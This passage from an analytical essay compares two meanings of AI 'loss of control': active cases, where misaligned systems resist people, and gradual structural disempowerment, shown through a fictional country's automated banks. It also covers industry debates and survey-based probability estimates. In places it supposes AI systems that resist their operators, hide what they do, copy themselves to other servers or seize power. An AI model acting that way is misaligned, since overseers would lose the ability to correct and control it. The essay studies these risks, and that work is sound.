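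The demanding version has a drawback too, because a regulator who waits until a case clearly qualifies will act too late. In year eight, when Dellen's banks still employ a few loan officers, nobody can be sure whether the country is heading for a lasting loss or ordinary drift that the next parliament will fix.

### Different problems, different remedies

Tomas could drop the historical argument and return to the difference in remedies. Misalignment calls for work by developers, who can train a model differently, test it for deception and contain it if it misbehaves. Structural disempowerment calls for competition policy, new rules on labour and tax, and democratic reform. If a law required developers to "prevent loss of control" and the term covered both problems, a company could test its model thoroughly, find no sign of deception, and report that it had complied. The banks would carry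 on as before, and the competition authority, which could slow them down, might assume that loss of control was a matter for AI laboratories.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* shows both the benefits and the risks of a shared label. It divides loss of control into adversarial cases, in which a system works against people, and accidental cases, which arise from the way systems and institutions fit together. The accidental cases include gradual disempowerment and AI agents that interact too fast for people to supervise. The paper recommends escalating measures for adversarial cases, up to shutting down power supplies in the worst case. For accidental cases, it recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic stops, similar to stock market halts, that institutions prepare in advance and can quickly reset.

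So one label can cover two kinds of problem with separate remedies. But even the accidental subcategory combines problems that need different treatment, because circuit breakers suit the flash crash much better than they suit Dellen. Circuit breakers rely on accidental trouble ending once people disconnect the systems. If Dellen halted its loan systems for an afternoon, it would still have no loan officers the next morning.

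Ines can reply that medicine often uses one word for a condition with several causes. Anaemia means that the blood carries too little haemoglobin, and a patient can get it by bleeding, by eating too little iron or by failing to absorb vitamin B12. Iron tablets won't cure a lack of B12, but doctors still find the word useful because it describes what is wrong with the patient and prompts them to look for the cause. Safety engineers do something similar when they start from an outcome, such as an explosion, and work back through everything that could cause it. Kasirzadeh likewise classes both sudden and gradual routes to catastrophe as existential risk.

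The comparison supports Ines only in part. A blood test can detect anaemia whatever its cause, and one doctor is usually responsible for finding out why the patient has it. Loss of control has no such test, and no official is responsible for tracing each case to its cause. The nuclear industry may be a closer comparison. Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" there can refer to a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or to the loss of a licensed radioactive source. The phrase causes little trouble if people are also told which one has happened, which they need to know because the first could require evacuating a city and the second only searching a storeroom.

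### False alarms

A broad label could also cause the false alarms that Stix and colleagues warn about. Suppose a regulator receives 200 reports of loss of control a year under an inclusive definition. Four of them concern AI systems that resisted their operators, and the rest concern institutions that have become too dependent on AI. The regulator has the staff to investigate 50. If it picks reports at random, it will investigate only one of the four on average. Under a narrow definition, it might receive ten reports and could investigate all of them.

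It could achieve nearly the same thing by adding a question to the form about whether the system had resisted a human instruction. The staff would then start with the four cases marked yes. This works if the people who fill in the form can tell, but they might not be able to if the system concealed what it was doing. The question also wouldn't change how newspapers use the term. If a dozen headlines about loss of control turned out to concern slow loan approvals, readers might pay less attention to the next one, about a model that had copied itself to another company's servers.

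Narrow definitions can instead cause complacency. A government that reads every year that no AI system has escaped control may conclude that people are firmly in charge. The size of either risk is unclear, so the argument from false alarms is a reason to specify the type of case every time, but only a weak reason to prefer one definition.

### Power that people give up on purpose

Dellen's banks handed over their decisions voluntarily. It may seem odd to say that people have lost power they knowingly gave up, just as a woman who gives her house to her children hasn't lost the house.

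In November 2026 this question became part of a public argument among AI companies. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The reasoning was that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, it is irrational or even unethical not to let it. Mills cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also reported his view that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided less well. A spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

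Amodei rejected the report the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. A second Axios article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), reports that he distinguished handing governance to AI, which he opposes, from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is desirable in many cases. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

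Not everyone accepted the denial. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address the earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from statements by other Anthropic leaders. But the earlier remarks are mostly about particular kinds of decision, and someone can, without contradiction, want AI to make many of those decisions and want elected governments to stay in charge.

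The distinction between governance and tasks is sensible, but it would not have protected Dellen. Approving a loan and choosing a tax return to audit are both tasks. Nobody proposed that AI should govern the country. Each bank automated a task, and after thirty years those tasks made up most of the country's credit policy. Amodei said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, which leaves room for a response, but somebody would have to notice when a collection of tasks had become a form of government.

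Rival companies proposed other limits. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit might prevent a dramatic handover, but it would do little about Dellen's loan systems, which only had to be better than a loan officer.

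### Choosing together and choosing separately

People can consent to a transfer of power in different ways. Suppose Dellen had held a referendum in year one and, after a fair campaign, 60 percent of voters had chosen to let AI systems decide on lending for ten years, with enough loan officers kept trained to take over again afterwards. That would be a delegation, like the one to the Bank of England, and Ines would have no reason to call it loss of control.

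If the same majority had voted to make the transfer permanent and dismiss the loan officers, the case would be less clear. The voters of year one knew what they were giving up, but their children, who can't change the arrangement in year thirty, never agreed to it. In ordinary language, a loss can be voluntary. People still say that Scotland lost its independence in 1707, even though its parliament voted for union with England. So consent mainly affects whether anyone has grounds to complain about the result, which is a question about values, and has much less effect on whether the result counts as a loss of control.

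The change in Dellen involved neither kind of vote. Suppose each customer gains 30 a year from cheaper and faster loans, and would pay 100 a year to live in a country where elections still affected lending. One customer's choice of bank makes no noticeable difference to the country's politics, so each takes the cheaper loan. Once everyone has done so, each is 30 better off as a borrower and 100 worse off as a citizen. They all made an informed choice about a loan, but nobody chose the net loss of 70 that resulted from all the choices together. If they had valued the influence of elections on lending at only 10 a year, they would all have been better off, and might well have voted for the same result.

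Consent also means little from people who think they have no alternative. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard that there is a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the main force in society. Ball said people in the industry share this view because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a version of the lecture, gives Ball's personal views on where AI might take society in the long run. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected AI to rule humanity and said, "It's not my preferred outcome". That is one anonymous remark, but the employee's position resembles that of Alder's manager, who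 would also have preferred that neither lender delegated.

Elected leaders can't fully supply the missing consent either. In 2025, after the Swedish prime minister acknowledged using AI in his work, critics objected that they "didn't vote for ChatGPT". An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) agreed that voters had never handed policy decisions to such a tool, even if its suggestions were sound. The criticism goes too far if he only asked for advice, since voters don't elect a prime minister's human advisers either, and they could still vote him out. Voters in Dellen can replace their government as well, but the next one will depend on the same systems. A referendum in year three, while the loan officers were still at work, would have let them decide whether to accept that dependence. If they vote against it in year thirty, ending it will take years.

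## How counting it changes the assessed likelihood

Ines counts futures like Dellen's as loss of control and Tomas doesn't, so someone who compared only their estimates might think she is more worried about AI than he is. The size of the gap between their estimates depends on how likely each kind of loss is and how likely the two are to happen together.

### Combining the two probabilities

Let *A* be the event that a severe active loss of control happens by 2100, and let *S* be the event that structural disempowerment does. Under the narrow definition, the probability of loss of control is P(A). Under the inclusive definition, it is the probability that at least one of the two happens:

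P(A or S) = P(A) + P(S) − P(A and S)

The formula subtracts P(A and S) because adding the other two terms counts every future with both kinds of loss twice.

Suppose Ines and Tomas both think that an active loss of control (A) has a 5 percent chance and structural disempowerment (S) a 10 percent chance. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 50 contain A and 100 contain S. If no future contains both, 150 contain at least one, so the chance of at least one is 15 percent. If all 50 futures with A also contain S, that chance is 10 percent. If the two are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely, 5 futures contain both and the chance is 14.5 percent.

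So Tomas reports 5 percent and Ines reports between 10 and 15 percent. With any *coherent* estimates, meaning estimates that obey the rules of probability, her figure can't be lower than his, because she counts every future that he counts. The figures would be equal only if structural disempowerment never happened without an active loss.

The higher figure comes from the inclusive definition, not from new evidence of danger. If an institute reported 5 percent one year, then adopted that definition and reported 14.5 percent the next, a newspaper could truthfully write that the estimate had almost tripled, even though the institute had learned nothing new about AI. Tomas's 5 percent isn't reassuring either, because he thinks structural disempowerment is just as likely as Ines does and only classifies it differently.

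### When one kind of loss affects the other

The two outcomes probably aren't independent, although assuming they are simplifies the arithmetic. An active loss of control could prevent structural disempowerment. If a misaligned system seized power in 2035, the gradual loss of human influence in banks and ministries would never finish. If people then regained control, governments might be frightened enough to keep human staff. Structural disempowerment could also prevent an active loss of control, if the obedient systems that ran everything were better than people at catching a disobedient one. If each outcome always prevented the other, the total probability would be the full 15 percent.

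One kind of loss could also make the other more likely, since institutions that depend on AI give a misaligned system more ways to take control. Suppose structural disempowerment still has a 10 percent chance, and an active loss has a 30 percent chance in futures with it and a 2 percent chance in futures without it. The overall chance of an active loss, P(A), is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 percent. Both happen in 3 percent of futures, so the chance of at least one is 4.8 + 10 − 3 = 11.8 percent.

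An assessor who has overlooked this link might give an active loss a 2 percent chance in every future. Her total is also 11.8 percent (2 + 10 − 0.2). When she learns about the link, her narrow estimate more than doubles but her inclusive estimate doesn't change, because all the extra active losses happen in futures she had already counted. If she published only the inclusive figure, readers couldn't tell from it that she had learned something important about misaligned systems.

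### Longer horizons

The end date can matter more than the formula. Structural disempowerment may take decades, as it did in Dellen, while an active loss might happen soon after someone builds a capable enough system. These invented figures illustrate what follows if so:

| Horizon | Active loss | Structural disempowerment | At least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
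| 30 years | 6% | 5% | 10.7% |
| 75 years | 7% | 20% | 25.6% |

Over ten years, the choice of definition hardly matters. Over seventy-five, the inclusive estimate is more than three times the narrow one.

Real risks may not follow this pattern. Rapid progress in AI could compress the slow process into a few years, and a misaligned system could behave well for decades before it acted. A longer horizon also gives people more time to recover, so the probability that structural disempowerment is *still in place* at the end can fall as the horizon gets longer, even though the probability that it has happened *at some point* cannot. If it happens in 20 percent of futures and people recover in a quarter of those cases, 15 percent of futures end with people disempowered. A survey question has to specify which of these probabilities respondents should estimate.

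### Two experts who seem to agree

Farida and Owen advise a minister, who asks each for the probability of loss of control by 2100. Farida gives A a 20 percent chance and S a 10 percent chance. Owen gives A a 1 percent chance and S a 30 percent chance. Both treat A and S as independent.

On the narrow definition, Farida puts the likelihood of loss of control at 20 percent and Owen puts it at 1 percent. On the inclusive definition, Farida multiplies the chances of avoiding each kind of loss, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and reports the remaining 28 percent. Owen does the same calculation, 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693, and reports about 31 percent.

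A minister who saw only these two totals would think her advisers agreed. If, like most people, she pictured loss of control as machines turning against their makers, she would also think both advisers put the chance of this at about 30 percent, which is thirty times Owen's estimate. She might even conclude that Owen was slightly more worried about misalignment than Farida.

The minister could then easily spend her budget badly. If research on misaligned systems removed the risk of an active loss and left everything else unchanged, Farida's total would fall from 28 to 10 percent, but Owen's would fall only from about 31 to 30. If new laws removed the risk of structural disempowerment instead, Farida's would fall to 20 percent and Owen's to 1. The two advisers would therefore recommend quite different policies, and the minister would not know why.

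The narrow definition can hide just as much. Two other advisers might both give A a 5 percent chance, while one gives S a 1 percent chance and the other gives it 40 percent. If A and S are independent, their inclusive totals are about 6 and 43 percent. The minister can avoid both problems by asking for the chance of A, the chance of S, and the chance that both happen.

### Likelihood in the international reports

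A minister would learn little about S from the two full editions of the international report. In both, the summary of the chapter on loss of control says that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". The 2025 summary doesn't specify which kind of loss it means, and the chapter describes passive and active cases, so a hurried reader could take the remark to cover both.

In the body of the chapter, the *International AI Safety Report* describes disagreement specifically about the likelihood of *active* loss of control over the next several years. Some experts find it implausible, some find it likely, and some see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. According to the report, the likelihood depends mainly on whether AI systems will become able to undermine control and whether they would use that ability. Neither factor would help anyone estimate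 the chance of a history like Dellen's, where the systems never undermine anyone.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Their chapter covers only active cases, so both this disagreement and their judgement that current systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control concern only those cases. That judgement is therefore no reassurance about institutions that depend on AI.

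Neither edition gives a probability for structural cases, and specialists are also reluctant to offer one. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are, and gives no figure. Davidson makes a rough guess about the disempowerment of all humans, but only compares it with other outcomes and gives no probability for any of them.

### What surveys have asked

Surveys do produce numbers, but most of them either combine A and S in one question or leave S out.

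A survey from August 2020 came fairly close to separating them. It asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. Three scenarios involved misaligned systems, including both parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The other two were war and deliberate misuse. The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent.

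Christiano's first part, in which systems pursue what people can measure, is the closest of the five scenarios to structural disempowerment, but it involves thinly spread misalignment. Respondents would presumably have put a case with fully obedient systems under "other", along with everything else the survey left out. The figures also assume that a catastrophe has happened. Someone who gives such a catastrophe a 10 percent chance, and one scenario 12 percent of that, gives the scenario a 1.2 percent chance overall.

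The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In the survey's most general question on the subject, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

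That question doesn't specify a cause. A respondent could count misaligned systems, malicious users and a gradual loss of influence, provided the result was severe and permanent. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who answered the survey, later regretted taking part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported his objection that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The question can serve that purpose, but nobody can divide its 5 percent into a part for A and a part for S.

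People who repeat the results also tend to drop the word "disempowerment". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean of 14.4 percent from a version of the question with a 100-year limit, and calls the figure extinction risk. The same paper warns that published estimates of "doom" differ in whether they mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried to find out why such estimates differ so much. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project with 22 participants, half of them sceptical about the danger from AI and half concerned about it. Reading and discussion hardly brought the two groups closer together. By the end, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by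 2100 at 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 20 percent.

The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which either the world economy or the human population stays tiny for a million years. A prosperous world in which people had no influence would not count, so we can't infer from the gap between 0.12 and 20 percent how the groups would have estimated S.

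The groups came much closer when asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. The median sceptic gave this a 30 percent chance and the median concerned participant 40 percent. The sceptics seem to have doubted the speed and severity of the danger more than its existence. But this question had both a longer horizon and a broader list of outcomes, so nobody can tell how much each narrowed the gap. The similar totals may also hide disagreement, as Farida's and Owen's do. The question still left out futures in which people live well but have lost their influence.

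Another question in the project came closer to structural disempowerment. It asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. This could happen without anyone dying or any AI system rebelling. But one reader pointed out that it is unclear whether displacement includes cases where people follow the advice of AI systems that represent their interests. The researchers noted that some participants might not consider the outcome bad.

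### The newer surveys

AI researchers have made rapid progress since 2023, so those answers are now mainly of historical interest. Grace ran another round in 2024, but AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results of that round as "coming soon".

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey round by the Forecasting Research Institute, which has a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction. It defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses rapidly until 2030, the median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe of that size a 1 percent chance by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08, 1 and 2 percent. The estimate therefore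 depends heavily on the time horizon, even for a risk defined by deaths. Dellen would not count as a catastrophe under this definition at any date, because nobody there dies.

In the same round, the median expert saw a roughly 25 percent chance that, in the rapid scenario, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Their citizens would lose a serious amount of influence, but a dictator could still steer the country. Dellen's loss is different because no one there can steer its lending, even though it still holds elections. Neither figure can therefore be used in place of S.

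In a February 2026 survey, 59 of the people due to attend a meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. These respondents are much more worried than AI researchers in general, and they attended the meeting partly because of that worry.

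The respondents' comments are more informative than the median answer because they show that people answering the same question were estimating the probability of different events. One respondent didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put the probability of extinction below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and not necessarily a bad one. A third asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

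*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses separate categories, which should make structural risks easier to see. When its experts chose the three risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030, "overreliance and unsafe use" came eighth out of 24, but it came twentieth in the severity ratings. The five-year horizon probably lowers the ranking of any risk that takes decades to develop. The experts also rated severity and likelihood only for risks within their own expertise, so each category has a different set of raters. Combining two categories with the formula would mix the views of people who never considered both.

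In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the general question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10 percent, and nine out of ten models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Kauk also made each model choose the most likely cause from a list of four. On average, 88 percent of answers named "rogue AI", and 10 percent named an "AI race", a category that includes companies and governments ceding control to AI under competitive pressure.

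The share of answers that name a risk doesn't measure that risk's share of the probability, so the answers don't imply a 1 percent chance of competitive delegation, or a tenth of the 10 percent. If every model attributed 60 percent of the danger to rogue AI and 40 percent to an AI race, all of them would name rogue AI and none would name the race. The "AI race" category also includes accidents with autonomous weapons, which have little to do with Dellen. The answers aren't independent evidence about the risk either. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the figures plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

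### Why survey answers can break the rule

A survey can produce a higher median probability for a narrow category than for a broader one that includes it, although a coherent person would never assign probabilities this way. In the 2023 survey, one version of the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. Its median was 10 percent, twice the median for the question that allowed any AI-related cause. Every catastrophe that fits the narrower question also fits the general one, so the general question should have had at least as high a median.

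Different groups answered the two versions, so respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because people like to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, and a modest shift in opinion can double the median. According to Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

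The wording probably had some effect. A specific cause makes an outcome easier to imagine, and people tend to judge what they can easily imagine as more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California that caused a deadly flood than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Similarly, "inability to control" may bring to mind a definite story that "future AI advances" does not. Structural disempowerment has no villain and no single dramatic event, so a survey that doesn't describe it may get estimates that are too low. A survey that tells Dellen's story in detail could push estimates too high.

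The answer also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event, asked a version of the general question before the event began, gave a mean of 50.5 percent, compared with the 2023 mean of 16.2 percent. They had chosen to attend, the wording was slightly different, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had progressed for more than two years. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed to the difference.

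Even when every expert's answers are coherent and complete, the formula doesn't work on medians. Suppose one expert gives A 20 percent and S zero, another gives A zero and S 20 percent, and a third gives both zero. The medians for A and S are both zero, but the median for at least one of them happening is 20 percent, because two of the three experts give it that chance. Something like this happened in the 2020 survey, where the medians for the three scenarios with misaligned systems add up to at most 37.5 percent, but the median respondent's own total was 50 percent.

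A survey can avoid most of these problems by asking the same people about A, S and both, and applying the formula to each person's answers before taking a median. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar when it asked its panel about AI-related catastrophes and about catastrophes from any cause. For the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 10 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause. These medians are in the correct order, since the second category includes the first.

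### What an estimate of structural disempowerment would need

Even a better survey would collect only guesses unless the respondents had something to base their estimates on. They would first need a description of S precise enough for two forecasters to agree later on whether it had happened. For example, they could estimate the probability that by 2060, new governments in at least ten of the twenty largest economies will be unable to change lending, taxes or public spending by a stated amount within five years. The description would also have to specify whether good outcomes count, because, as 80,000 Hours observes, some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia run by benevolent AI systems.

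Forecasters could then break the event into steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a path on which people transfer important authority to AI, their meaningful influence erodes, and they lose any realistic way to restore it. According to the paper, each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one doesn't support the whole path. If the steps have chances of 60, 50 and 30 percent, each assuming that the previous step has happened, the path has a 9 percent chance. If each figure is 10 points higher, the path has a 16.8 percent chance. So forecasters who differ only slightly about each step can reach very different estimates for S.

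Each step needs different evidence. To measure the transfer of authority, researchers could record what share of loan, tax and purchasing decisions a person reviews and sometimes changes. To measure the erosion of influence, they could check whether elections, strikes and boycotts still change what institutions do after those institutions come to rely on AI. Comparing early and late adopters would help if the two groups were otherwise similar. If elections still changed lending as much in heavily automated regions as elsewhere, that would count against the theory. The best evidence on whether people could still reverse the change would come from institutions that tried to work without AI and recorded what they lost by doing so.

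Forecasters can also look for early events that should change their minds. Owen, who gives S a 30 percent chance, might raise this to 40 percent if, by 2030, a large tax authority tries to work without AI for a month and fails, and lower it to 20 percent if it succeeds. These numbers are consistent if he thinks success and failure are equally likely, because 30 is the average of 40 and 20. Rosenberg and colleagues had participants search for questions of this kind about existential catastrophe. One of the best they found would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups by 2030. Forecasters of structural disempowerment will probably converge no faster, because they have fewer measurements to argue about.
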